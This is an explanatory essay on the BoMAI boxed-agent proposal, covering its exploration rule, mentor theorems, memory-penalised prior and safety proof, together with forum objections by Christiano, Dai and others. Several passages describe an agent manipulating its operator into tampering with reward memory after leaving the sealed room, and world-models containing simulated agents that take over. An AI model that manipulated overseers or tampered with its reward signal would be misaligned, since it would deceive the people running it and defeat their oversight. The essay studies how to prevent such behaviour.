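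The agent has to try terrible actions because only trying them can rule out that one leads to a huge reward. On the forum, Cohen said that such an agent would have to try killing everyone "to make sure it's not a weird cheat code". A commenter suggested that BoMAI could safely explore for itself as long as the operator was easy to manipulate. Cohen replied that it would try every computable policy, including those of other advanced AIs, until it died.

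The sealed room offers less protection if the agent explores for itself. The argument that BoMAI has no use for outside power applies only to actions it takes to earn reward. An exploring agent would choose its texts for what it might learn from them, and some of those texts could lead the operator to do harm after leaving the room.

Cohen's solution depends on the fact that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as whatever policy explores for it. If a person explores, the agent reaches at least that person's level, and the exploration is only as dangerous as that person typing to an operator in a sealed room.

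The agent still decides when to explore, and a fixed schedule could miss rare events. Suppose a feature of the environment appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t would observe that feature only once on average over its entire lifetime, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a schedule whose exploration probability fell more slowly would still miss even rarer events. BoMAI's exploration instead depends on its uncertainty. If hypotheses with substantial weight disagree about what the mentor would find in the coming episode, the expected gain for that episode rises, however long the agent has been running.

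### Why the agent plans with one world-model

BoMAI plans with only its most probable world-model, whereas Inq and AIXI plan with a weighted mixture of all their world-models. Cohen explained on the forum that he chose a single model because bad world-models in a mixture can combine their influence.

Suppose an accurate world-model has a weight of 0.4 and sixty bad ones have 0.01 each. All sixty-one predict a reward of 0.5 for doing the task. The bad ones also predict a reward of 1 for a harmful plan, while the accurate one predicts 0. The harmful plan has an expected reward of 0.6 under the mixture, so an agent that used the mixture would choose it. An agent that used only the most probable world-model would do the task.

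Cohen was particularly worried about world-models whose predictions come from simulated agents with aims of their own. He bet that in a mixture, a group of these with a fiftieth of the posterior weight could take over the world. If the agent plans with only the top-ranked world-model, lower-ranked ones have no influence, or as Cohen wrote, "if you're not first, you're last". But a bad world-model that ranks first then determines the whole plan, so the design relies heavily on the prior to keep bad world-models out of first place.

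A single world-model also learns more slowly than a mixture. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* bounds the total prediction error in terms of w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The bound grows with ln(1/w) for a mixture but with 1/w for the single best hypothesis. If w is one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 14 and 1/w is a million. The 1/w bound can't be improved in general, because in some cases the errors do add up to that much.

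Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that if a countable list of hypotheses includes the true one, the predictions of the single most probable hypothesis converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the environment keeps changing or lets the agent make mistakes it can never undo.

### How often the agent needs the mentor

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about what the agent learns. All four rely on the Prior Support Assumption, which requires that the agent's prior give some weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Whether any program could satisfy this assumption is a separate problem. The theorems also require the prior to have finite entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is at the start. The entropy is the sum, over all hypotheses, of weight × ln(1 ÷ weight). For two equally likely hypotheses, it is ln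 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Theorem 1, the Limited Exploration Theorem, concerns the probability that the agent hands an episode to the mentor. If you square that probability for each episode and add up the squares over the agent's whole life, the expected total is finite.

The agent expects to learn at least p²/η from one episode, where p is the probability that the mentor gets the episode. Let G be the amount the agent expects to learn if the mentor does get it. Overall, the agent expects to learn at least p × G, because it cannot expect to learn a negative amount from an episode it handles itself. By the rule in step 3, p is at most η × G, so G is at least p/η and p × G is at least p²/η.

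Second, the total amount the agent can learn is limited. Each hypothesis's contribution to the gain in an episode contains ln(new weight ÷ old weight). Adding these logarithms over many episodes cancels the intermediate weights and leaves ln(latest weight ÷ prior weight). No weight can exceed 1, so this is at most ln(1 ÷ prior weight). Averaging this bound over all hypotheses by prior weight gives the entropy of the prior. The sum of p²/η over all episodes is therefore at most the entropy, and the sum of p² is at most η × entropy.

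Third, this limit is an expectation under the agent's own prior beliefs, and the theorem is about the real world. The agent's expectation is a weighted sum with one term for each pair of world-model and mentor policy. One of those pairs is the true one, whose prior weight is that of the true environment times that of the true mentor policy. None of the terms is negative, so the true pair's term cannot exceed the whole sum. Dividing by its weight gives the bound:

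expected sum of p² ≤ η × entropy of the prior ÷ (prior weight of the true environment × prior weight of the true mentor policy)

In the example with long and short answers, the entropy is 0.693 and the true environment has a prior weight of 0.5. The mentor's policy has a weight of 1 because the agent already knows it. The bound is therefore 0.693 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39. Each episode in which the agent has at least a 10% chance of asking for help adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be at most 139 such episodes.

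The bound would be enormous in a realistic case. If the true environment had a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, dividing by that weight would by itself multiply the bound by more than 10³⁰. The theorem guarantees that the total is finite but gives no useful estimate of how long the agent will need its mentor.

### From accurate predictions to human-level reward

The most probable world-model predicts what would happen if the mentor took over, and Theorem 2 shows that these predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

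The proof starts from a lemma that the posterior weight of the truth does not approach zero. Under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of this weight is never expected to increase. By a standard theorem, a positive quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the weight of the truth always stays at or above some positive value z.

Suppose the most probable world-model is wrong by ε about how a mentor episode might go. Both that world-model and the true one have substantial weight, so a mentor episode could shift the weights noticeably. Neither the expected gain nor the probability of asking for help can then be close to zero. But by Theorem 1 that probability falls to zero, so errors as large as ε can happen only finitely often, however small ε is.

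The agent does not know z, so it cannot use this argument to tell how accurate it is at any given moment. The guarantee is also loose. With η = 1, z = 0.1 and an error of ten percentage points, the proof's formula guarantees only about a one-in-eight-million chance of asking for help. The real chance may be much higher, but a low chance of asking is not good evidence that the agent's predictions are accurate.

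Theorem 3 makes the same claim about the agent's own behaviour. The argument uses an outside observer who knows how BoMAI chooses its actions and predicts everything that happens in the room. If the observer and BoMAI start with the same prior over world-models, they always have the same most probable world-model. By Hutter's result, the observer's predictions converge to the truth. Since the agent eventually acts for itself in most episodes, those predictions must also become accurate about the agent's own plans.

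Theorem 4, the Human-Level Intelligence Theorem, combines the other three. Once predictions are accurate, so are estimates of expected reward, because an episode's total reward has a fixed maximum. The agent chooses a plan for which its most probable world-model predicts at least as much reward as for any other policy, including the mentor's. If the estimates for the plan and for the mentor are each within 0.1 of the truth, the plan can fall short of the mentor by at most 0.2. As the errors shrink, so does the largest possible shortfall. For any given amount, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward falls below the mentor's by more than that amount in only finitely many episodes.

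### How much the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 allows the agent to keep asking for help forever. Suppose the probability of a mentor episode were 1/i in episode i. The squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.64, well within what the theorem allows, but the sum of the probabilities would be infinite. If the episodes were independent, the agent could expect about 14 mentor episodes in the first million and 21 in the first billion, and with probability 1 they would continue forever.

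Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that an artificial general intelligence that relies on a human mentor is not much of an achievement. They reply that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, and that the designers could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent. Without the mentor, the agent would no longer be guaranteed to keep improving.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the probability of asking for help declines steadily. In the 2020 conference paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote that it "essentially" means the probability shrinks faster than 1/√i with probability 1. The 2021 paper makes this claim only about the average probability, and even that does not strictly follow. If the probability were 1/k in episode 2ᵏ and zero in every other episode, the squares would again add up to about 1.64. But in episode 2²⁰, roughly the millionth, the agent would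 have a 5% chance of asking for help, while 1/√i would be less than 0.1%. Such peaks are useful if the agent has just met something it does not understand, but anyone scheduling the mentor's time could not rely on a smooth decline.

A more serious limitation of Theorem 4 is that it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. Suppose that BoMAI's advice in its third episode is so bad that the operator never again gives a reward above 0.2. A mentor who took over afterwards would also get no more than 0.2, so the agent could match the mentor and satisfy the theorem. A mentor who had handled every episode from the start might have earned far more.

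Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this about similar guarantees in their paper on curiosity, writing that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Paul Christiano made a related point on the forum. He thought this kind of long-run safety was easier to achieve than Cohen had made it sound, because the argument depends on the implicit assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

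"Human-level" here means earning at least as much reward as this particular mentor would earn from this particular operator. If the mentor knows little about cancer, matching the mentor's research proposals is not impressive. The authors argue that, with enough relevant data from the operator, the agent will learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research even with such a mentor.

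This may well happen, but the theorems alone do not imply it. Suppose there is an excellent kind of answer that the mentor never gives. The true world-model predicts a high reward for it, and a rival world-model with four times the weight predicts a low one. Their predictions are otherwise identical. The agent plans with the rival, so it never tries the excellent answer. Since the mentor never tries it either, the ratio of the two models' weights stays at four to one forever. Calling in the mentor would not help to distinguish the models, so the rule gives the agent no reason to do it. The agent corrects its overestimates because it tries those plans and gets less reward than it predicted, but it can underrate a plan forever.

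Some experimental evidence supports the authors' view. The paper on curiosity also introduces Mentee, an agent that asks a mentor for help on the same principle but has no episodes. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and better than agents guaranteed to become optimal. The authors also point out that the first expert-level programs for Go and StarCraft learned partly from human play. However, those programs then practised against versions of themselves, a form of exploration that BoMAI lacks.

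Christiano doubted that superhuman performance would be worth the computation it required. BoMAI plans by exhaustive search, so the number of times it consults its world-model grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Christiano bet that BoMAI would not be smarter than a group of that many people. Such a group could match BoMAI by dividing up the same search, and would probably find a better method. Cohen answered that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search, and that he had not claimed to know how to build general intelligence efficiently. BoMAI could still outperform its one mentor if Christiano is right, since he was objecting to the amount of computation.

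## Why the room is not enough: the penalty on memory

BoMAI may plan with a world-model that is wrong about what a reward is. Outside events cannot change the number the operator enters, but the computer stores that number in a memory cell, which someone could alter later. Cohen and colleagues describe a plan in which the agent tricks the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts some process that ends with the cell being tampered with.

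### Two world-models that fit the same data

Two world-models give different predictions about whether this plan would increase the agent's reward. In the first, the operator model, the reward for a step is the number the operator enters. In the second, the memory model, it is the number the computer's memory holds at some later date, perhaps after a year.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and doing the task would earn 7 points. The agent could instead spend the episode talking the operator into an errand that has a 0.8 chance of filling the memory cells with 1s. The operator finds this talk unhelpful and gives it only 3 points. The task is worth 7 under both the operator model and the memory model. The errand is worth 3 under the operator model but 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 under the memory model, so an agent that plans with the memory model chooses the errand. It also has a use for outside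 power, because more power could raise the 0.8 chance.

As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the number in the cell is the number the operator entered. Both models then give the same probability to every reward the agent receives, so the ratio between their weights never changes. If the memory model starts with four times the weight of the other model, it will continue to have four times the weight.

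The theorems about learning do not help, because both models can be perfectly accurate about what the agent and its mentor actually do, as long as neither causes tampering.

The memory model belongs to a family of similar world-models. A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that the agent might want episode 117 to happen many times. Suppose a world-model equates the reward in episode 117 with the reward given to a randomly chosen copy of the agent running episode 117 somewhere in the world. The agent could then gain by getting people to run many copies under generous operators. Cohen replied that this model has the same form as the memory model, because it also requires the operator to leave the room and do something. He added that if two copies ever received different rewards, that would be evidence against it.

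Cohen and colleagues draw the general lesson that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself show that an agent will behave well.

### Could the agent learn by trying?

Christiano thought evidence would eventually solve the problem. If the agent tries to have its memory altered, the two models predict different rewards, so the attempt tests them. In the example, the memory model gives the errand a 0.2 probability of failing, and the operator model gives it a probability of 1. One failure therefore changes the odds in favor of the memory model from 4:1 to 0.8:1, and the operator model becomes more probable. Christiano concluded that the agent could act on the false model only a finite number of times, and that a proof about the long run needed no special device to guard against it.

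Cohen accepted the logic but sought a proof that did not depend on the agent behaving dangerously in the meantime. He wanted the agent's predictions about untried actions to become harmless without anyone having to test them.

Cohen's aim is the better one for a safety proof, because a successful attempt to tamper with the computer would leave altered numbers in the record from which the agent learns. Those numbers would favour the memory model, so the agent would not be corrected. Christiano's argument assumes that the computer keeps working as intended, but the agent would be trying to change that.

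Christiano also doubted that a fix aimed at memory would be enough, since many other things resemble memory and could cause the same problem. Cohen could not think of another plausible and dangerous example, but he gave little weight to his failure to find one because he had taken months to notice the memory model.

### A machine with two phases

Since data cannot separate the two models, the prior has to. Cohen and colleagues make every world-model on BoMAI's list a Turing machine of one design, with five tapes:

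- The action tape lists the agent's actions, which the machine reads in order.
- The noise tape supplies random bits, so that the machine can produce chance outcomes.
- The output tape receives the observation and reward that the machine predicts after each action.
- A short work tape has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, each holding a 0 or a 1.
- A long work tape has no limit.

The machine alternates between two phases, neither of which has a time limit. During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the long tape. Between episodes, it can use the long tape freely, but it cannot write output. When it reads the first action of the next episode, the long tape locks again.

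The operator model fits this design well. Between episodes, the machine uses the long tape to compute what has happened in the world and what state the operator will be in on entering the room. It then copies the relevant information onto the short tape. During the episode, it needs to model only the room, which has finitely many states, so a finite tape is enough. After the episode, it uses the long tape again to compute everything that happened outside during the episode.

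The model can postpone that last calculation because the room is sealed. If a storm starts outside at the third step, it cannot affect the reward at the fourth, so the model can leave the storm until the episode is over. The authors call this treating the outside world as frozen, although the model still predicts that the world changes and only calculates those changes later.

To write the reward for the fourth step, the memory model has to work out what the memory cell will hold in a year, which depends on what the operator does after leaving. It has to predict those actions while the episode is still running and the long tape is locked. The extra work must fit on the short tape, so the memory model should need more of it.

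Limiting memory at all times would be simpler, but it could remove the true environment from the agent's list. What the operator brings into the next episode may depend on outside events too complicated for any fixed amount of memory. The long tape lets the true environment stay on the list, as the Prior Support Assumption requires.

### What the penalty counts

The penalty applies to world-models, before the agent has seen any data, and is based on how much working memory each one may use during an episode. Once a world-model ranks first, the agent chooses whatever plan earns the most reward in it. The plan itself is not penalized, however much it uses money, computers or people outside the room.

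The prior also does not penalise a world-model for containing a detailed outside world. A machine can simulate every city on Earth between episodes without penalty, but one that uses a thousand extra cells during an episode to predict the operator's moods more closely is penalised for all of them, even though that detail concerns the room. The penalty works against ambition only if dangerous world-models need more memory within an episode than the true one does. The Space Requirements Assumption is that they do.

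The 2021 version of the prior has this formula:

prior weight ∝ β^Space ÷ (S² × N), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

S is the number of internal states in the machine, and N is the number of machines with that many states. Dividing by N splits the weight equally among machines with the same number of states, and dividing by S² gives less weight to machines with more states. The factor β^Space is the penalty on memory.

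If two machines have the same number of states and β is one half, each extra cell in one machine halves its weight relative to the other. Twenty extra cells reduce it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. They would reduce it by a factor of only about 8 if β were 0.9, and by a factor of 10²⁰ if β were 0.1.

The formula counts states as well as cells because a machine can also use its states to store information. Multiplying the number of states by 2²⁰ lets a machine distinguish as many more situations as adding twenty cells does. In the 2020 conference paper, Cohen and colleagues counted only the cells and did not specify how the prior depended on the rest of the machine. The 2021 formula uses the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling that number adds the same penalty as adding one cell, in addition to the penalty for a more complicated machine.

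The penalty applies to each machine only once, whereas evidence accumulates. Suppose a world-model with twenty extra cells predicts better than its rival, so that each observation raises its relative weight by 10% on average. It makes up the factor of a million in 146 observations. The agent can therefore still learn that the world is complicated. The penalty has a lasting effect only between models whose predictions keep agreeing, such as the operator model and the memory model.

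The starting weights also favor machines with fewer states, which can offset the penalty on memory. An ordinary one-tape machine with two symbols has 4S possible instructions for each of the 2S entries in its table of rules, so there are (4S)^(2S) such machines with S states. A machine with ten states therefore starts with about 17,000 times the weight of one with eleven and the same short tape. If the memory model needed ten states and the operator model eleven, then at β = 0.5 the memory model would have to use at least 15 more cells than the operator model to start with less weight. At β = 0.1, five more would be enough. The designers can make the penalty outweigh such an advantage by choosing a small enough β, and the safety theorem concerns what happens as β approaches zero.

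### The earlier penalty on time

The first versions of the paper penalised computing time. Each world-model had a budget of steps per episode, and each step in the budget multiplied its prior weight by β. In the May 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues also gave every model a fixed number of extra steps over its lifetime to get its simulation of the world running.

Computation time alone does not distinguish the operator model from the memory model. Both must compute what happens outside between episodes, because those events affect the operator's next visit. The memory model does this computation sooner and can store the results.

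The amnesia drug broke the tie. The operator left through an antechamber, where a random process determined whether they were given the drug. A world-model received that outcome only after it had output the episode's rewards. To predict what would later happen to the memory cell, the memory model therefore had to run on an assumption about whether the operator would remember the session. Whenever the assumption was wrong, the model had simulated a future that did not occur and had to go back and simulate the other one.

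An appendix estimates how much time this would waste. The authors preferred a drug probability of one half, because the memory model would then have to go back half the time. They assumed that a clever model could reuse 90% of the work it had done on the wrong future, which they considered very cautious. On that basis, the memory model would be slower by 2.5% of the computation needed between episodes. If that computation took a billion steps, the memory model would need 25 million more than the operator model. Even with β at 0.999, this would reduce the memory model's weight by a factor of more than 10^10,000.

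The remedy had serious drawbacks. In half of all sessions, the operator would forget what the agent had said and could not tell anyone about it. The time penalty would also reduce the prior weight of the true world-model, which has to simulate the outside world too. With the same billion steps and the same β, that weight would shrink by a factor of more than 10^434,000. The bound on how often the agent asks its mentor for help has this weight in its denominator, so it would grow by the same factor.

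Wei Dai pointed out a related difficulty on the forum. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics exactly, so a penalty on time would push an exact model of the world very far down the list. Dai feared that the model at the top might instead contain a simulated intelligence that had found faster approximations and would later use its position to take over. Cohen answered that the theorems would still hold, which is true but doesn't address the long wait before they take effect. A penalty on memory would lower the exact model's rank much less, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one in a modest amount of memory if it has enough time, as Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed in the 1990s.

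### Three more assumptions

The time version relied on three assumptions besides prior support. One of them, the Useless Computation Assumption, was roughly that simulating the wrong future is never perfectly useful for simulating the right one. A commenter objected that simulating the operator's life after the session might help a model simulate the operator's mind, which does affect the reward. David Krueger, another commenter, won a $20 prize for adding that operators imagine the future when they decide what to type, so a good model of the operator would already contain part of that future.

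Cohen replied that the argument needed only some waste, and that no operator imagines everything that will matter in later episodes. He would have preferred the simpler assumption that the quickest way to simulate one possible future does not involve simulating another that excludes it, but he could not formalise it. The first commenter suspected that this assumption was false in general, because in a fractal world every detail of one future might appear somewhere inside the other.

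The second assumption took its final name, No Grue, from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He invented the colour "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't show which word to use in predictions. Cohen relied on this assumption to exclude world-models that predict well for a long time and then turn treacherous. The third, the Real-World Simulation Assumption, concerned how an accurate model's rewards relate to features of the real world.

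### Answers computed in advance

Christiano found a way around the time penalty in the draft Cohen first posted on the forum. The draft measured the simplicity of a world-model by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of its Turing machine. It penalised the machine's running time, but not the time the program took to write the description.

A short program could therefore simulate physics in advance, calculate the right prediction for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and write out a machine that only has to look up the predictions in a table. The program would be longer than a description of physics by just a few bits, plus the number needed to specify N.

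Christiano assumed that the true physics would need at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and that β was below 0.999. The time penalty would then divide the true model's weight by at least e^(10¹²). The table would avoid most of that penalty, so the true model could outweigh the table only if it took at least about 10¹² more bits to describe the table. But a short program can specify an N far larger than the number of episodes anyone will ever run.

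By his estimate, the true model would not win until N passed the busy beaver number for 10¹², which is roughly the longest that any program of that size can run before it stops. Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so the time penalty would have no effect until long after the agent had become extremely intelligent. The limit was still correct, but it guaranteed nothing within any period that people could live through.

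Cohen conceded the point, and Christiano won $90 for the objection. Cohen recalled thinking about precomputed answers but not noticing how bad the problem was before the limit.

In May 2019, Cohen and colleagues closed this loophole by penalizing the number of states in the machine instead of the length of the program. A machine could no longer have a huge table and be penalized only for the short program that wrote it. It had to either store the table in its own states, each of which added to the penalty, or build the table while running, which used up its limited number of steps.

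Cohen himself had raised a drawback of counting states when he defended the draft. Some universal Turing machines have very few states. Such a machine could read random bits from the noise tape as a program and run it, so it would count as one world-model but bring back the mixture BoMAI is designed to avoid. The later penalty on memory gives some protection, since the machine would need enough short tape to run the programs it read, but the prior still contains such machines.

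### From time to memory

In February 2020, the two-phase machine replaced both the time penalty and the drug. In a note added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called the new prior "totally different, and much better". The new prior made the Useless Computation and No Grue Assumptions obsolete.

The amnesia had been necessary because the two models did nearly the same total amount of work. The new prior penalizes memory use only while the episode is running. The operator model simulates the outside world between episodes, so that simulation adds no penalty, but the memory model is penalized for the space it uses even if it wastes no time.

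Precomputed answers are also less useful to a dangerous model under the new prior. Between episodes, a machine can calculate anything and store the results on the long tape. During the episode, however, it can read only what it has copied to the short tape. A full table for the memory model would need an entry for every possible course of the episode. In a ten-step episode with a hundred possible texts per step, even one bit for each sequence of texts would fill 10²⁰ cells.

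A dangerous model might not need the full table. It could use the operator's reward in ordinary cases and add a short rule, worked out between episodes, that predicts full reward whenever the agent's text sends the operator on a particular errand. This might take only a few more cells than the operator model uses. At β = 0.5, ten more cells would reduce the dangerous model's weight by a factor of about a thousand, but it could still outweigh the operator model if it used even one fewer state elsewhere.

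## What the safety theorem proves

A small enough β removes any advantage a dangerous world-model gets from having fewer states. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove their safety result, Theorem 5: as β approaches zero, the probability that, from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model approaches 1.

The proof needs an exact definition of "benign". A world-model only turns actions into observations and rewards. It doesn't specify what causes what, so nobody can tell by inspecting it whether its rewards depend on the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore define the term by comparing a world-model's output with real-world events.

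### Matching a world-model to reality

A real-world feature is anything about the state of the world expressible as a number between 0 and 1. "The reward the operator has entered since the agent's last action" is a feature, and so is the share of London's streetlamps that are on. A feature need not have a value at every moment, but it can serve as a reward only if it takes a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever the agent does. Cohen and colleagues call such a feature properly timed. They don't define a state of the world. They say that making the definition fully precise would be an "enormous" project, but that their argument only requires that this be possible in principle.

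A world-model models a feature if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the feature would have in reality, at every step and for every possible sequence of actions. If the real operator would give a polite answer a reward of 1 nine times in ten, the model must assign that reward a probability of exactly 0.9. It must be just as exact about texts the agent will never print. An agent that maximises reward according to such a model also maximises the feature in the real world.

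A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions caused. The operator model is benign because the agent's text affects the number the operator enters only through events in the room. The memory model is not benign because its rewards depend on the later contents of a memory cell, which the text can change by sending the operator on an errand. A model whose rewards match no feature also fails to meet the definition, even if it would do no harm.

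The definition of "benign" is broader than the word suggests. A model that correctly predicts that hypnosis would make the operator give the maximum reward is benign, because the hypnosis happens in the room. In a benign model, rewards may also depend on outside events that an earlier episode caused.

### Accuracy over the whole future

A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy from a given episode if the total variation distance between its predictions and the truth is at most ε, given the history so far and the policy the agent actually follows. This distance is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any one event.

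This is a strict standard because the event can concern the agent's entire future, so a small error that never goes away can produce a very large distance. Suppose the true chance of a reward of 1 is 0.60 at every step and a model's estimate is 0.61. The distance for a single step is only 0.01. Over 100,000 steps, the true probability of fewer than 60,500 rewards of 1 is about 99.9%, but under the model it is less than 0.1%.

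The standard doesn't cover a model's predictions about actions the agent never takes, but whether the model is benign depends on every possible sequence of actions. To prove that the agent ends up with a benign model, Cohen and colleagues have to infer from the model's accuracy on the actions taken that it is also harmless on the others.

This step relies on the Space Requirements Assumption: for small enough ε, with probability 1, any world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy from some episode onward but not benign uses more space than the true world-model. The strict standard of accuracy helps because it leaves fewer models for the assumption to cover, as Cohen and colleagues point out in the conference paper.

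### Keeping larger world-models out of first place

Lemma 4 concerns only the space that world-models use. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the most probable world-model uses no more space than the true one. The lemma holds for any policy, which is necessary because β influences which model the agent plans with, and therefore which actions it takes and what data it collects.

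In the proof, Cohen and colleagues group all the world-models that use more space than the true one and add up their weights. If any model in the group ranks first, the group's total weight must be at least as large as the true model's. They therefore only need to show that the total never reaches the true model's weight.

To catch up, the team's combined predictions would have to fit the data better than the true model's do, by a factor large enough to cancel the true model's initial lead. This factor starts at 1, and because the data come from the true environment, its expected value never rises. It behaves like the money of a gambler who enters a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow. The gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever having £100. So if the true model starts with more than 100 times the team's weight, the team has at most a 1% chance of ever catching up.

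The designers can make the true model's initial lead as large as they like by reducing β, because every member of the team uses more space than the true model and so loses weight relative to it.

Cohen and colleagues use this inequality only to limit the chance that the team takes the lead infinitely often, but it also limits the chance that the team ever leads. If the true world-model starts 100 to 1 ahead of the team, there is at least a 99% chance that no larger world-model ranks first in any episode, including the first.

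The published proof contains a small error that doesn't affect the lemma. Cohen and colleagues claim that whenever a model outside the team ranks first, it outweighs the whole team. But a model with a weight of 0.3 can rank first against seventy team members that weigh 0.01 each, or 0.7 together.

### Why the three conditions exclude a dangerous model

The proof of Theorem 5 combines three events:

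- **Accuracy:** from some episode on, the most probable world-model is always ε-accurate on-policy. This has probability 1 by Hutter's convergence theorem, provided the true environment is on the agent's list.
- **Space requirements:** every world-model that is ε-accurate but not benign uses more space than the true one. This has probability 1 by assumption.
- **Size:** from some episode on, the most probable world-model never uses more space than the true one. By Lemma 4, a small enough β brings the probability of this as close to 1 as the designers like.

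Suppose all three events occur, yet the agent plans with non-benign models in infinitely many episodes. Take one of these episodes that is late enough for the accuracy and size conditions to hold. The model the agent uses in that episode is accurate but not benign, so it must use more space than the true model. But by then the agent never uses a model that large, which is a contradiction. So if all three events occur, the agent must eventually stop planning with non-benign models.

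The accuracy and space requirements hold with probability 1, so any risk of failure comes from size. With a lead of 100 to 1, the agent eventually becomes benign with probability at least 99%.

Cohen and colleagues note that their proof, "like all results in computer science", also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. This is a normal assumption for a sorting program, but BoMAI might plan such tampering before it has learned not to. If such a plan succeeded, the theorem would no longer apply.

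### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem states that for every true environment that meets the assumptions, and every failure probability δ above zero, there is a threshold for β. If β is at or below that threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent reaches an episode after which every world-model it plans with is benign.

β comes after the environment in that sentence, so its value may depend on the environment. A true machine with more states starts with less weight and needs a smaller β, and the proof supplies no single β that works for all environments. If the designers knew that the truth was one of a million particular machines, they could take the smallest β that any of them required. In practice they would have to guess how large a machine it takes to describe the operator and the rest of the world exactly.

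For a given environment, however, one β deals with all the rival world-models together. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which concerned the earlier penalty on time, Wei Dai worried that a smaller β would make the agent go through more world-models before reaching the true one, giving dangerous models more chances to be chosen. Cohen told him to check the order of the quantifiers, because "One β works for all possibilities", meaning all of the infinitely many rivals. Treating the rivals as a group avoids the risk that each needs its own β and that these values shrink towards zero, leaving no positive β small enough for all of them.

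The safe episode comes last in the theorem's statement, so it can depend on everything before it, including chance. Two copies of BoMAI with the same β and operators who behave the same way could reach it at very different times. Nothing in the algorithm indicates when the agent has reached it.

### How small β has to be

Cohen and colleagues do not suggest a value for β. The following illustration, which is not theirs, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the true machine has 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ machines of that size, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Under the proof's argument, the true model must then outweigh the whole team by 100 to 1.

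The team includes every machine with the same length of short tape and 101 states. These machines alone must therefore have less than a hundredth of the true model's weight:

2¹⁰⁰ × (100/101)² × β^log₂(1.01) < 0.01

The factor 2¹⁰⁰ appears because the true model gets only its own share of the weight for 100-state machines, while the team gets all the weight for 101-state machines. The squared fraction comes from the part of the prior that favours fewer states. The last factor is the penalty for one extra state, which counts as log₂(1.01), or about 0.014, units of space. Because this exponent is so small, β has to be below about 2⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰ for the penalty to offset the factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

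Other members of the team are even closer to the true model in size. If the true machine has at least ten cells of short tape, the team includes machines with ten fewer cells and 102,401 states. These use only about 0.000014 units more than the true machine, and outweighing them by 100 to 1 requires a β below about 2⁻⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ machines is also low, since the formula for ordinary one-tape machines gives about 2¹⁷²⁹ with 100 states. Each doubling of the number of machines divides the β needed against the 101-state machines by about another 2⁷⁰.

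The prior in the conference paper avoids these near ties because it penalises only tape, so every member of the team uses at least one whole extra cell. If that prior divided the remaining weight among machines as the later prior does, a β of about 2⁻¹²¹ would be enough. But the assumption would then have to hold for tape alone, although a machine can also store information in its states.

All these values satisfy a condition that is sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Most models in the team would predict badly and drop out within a few episodes, and some of the rest are harmless. That leaves the dangerous models that keep agreeing with the truth, and a much milder β might be enough to rank them below it. A β of 0.1 was enough in the earlier comparison of an eleven-state operator model with a ten-state memory model that used five more cells. To rely on a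 milder value, though, the designers would need to know something about the rival models. The proof doesn't require that knowledge, because it excludes every model larger than the truth.

### What a harsh penalty costs

The penalty also applies to the true model. If β is 2⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰, each extra unit of space a world-model needs divides its weight by 2⁷⁴⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles one model's weight relative to another, so a model needs about 7,400 bits to offset each unit of space it uses beyond a cruder rival.

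If the true model needs 1,000 units more than the crude one and its better predictions gain it one bit per step, it would take the lead after 7.4 million steps, or 740,000 episodes of ten steps each. At one hour per episode, running day and night, that would take about 84 years. If β were one half, the true model would take the lead after 100 episodes.

The general bounds on learning become just as weak. Dividing the true model's prior weight by 2⁷⁴⁰⁰ multiplies the bound on how often BoMAI asks its mentor for help by 2⁷⁴⁰⁰. The bound on prediction errors for a learner that uses only its most probable hypothesis grows by the same factor. Hutter puts that bound at 21 × h ÷ w, where the learner predicts the next h observations and w is the true model's prior weight. Poland and Hutter (2005) showed in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that such bounds are sharp even when every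 hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias.

Dai asked how designers could find a value of β that was both safe and useful when trial and error might be fatal. With an extremely harsh penalty, the most probable world-model would copy random bits to its output, and the agent would learn nothing useful. As the designers relaxed the penalty, the agent would become more capable and at some point perhaps dangerous. Cohen advised designers to "Approach from below", since an agent with too small a β is useless but harmless. Dai replied that they could still overshoot the safe range unless they knew how wide it was.

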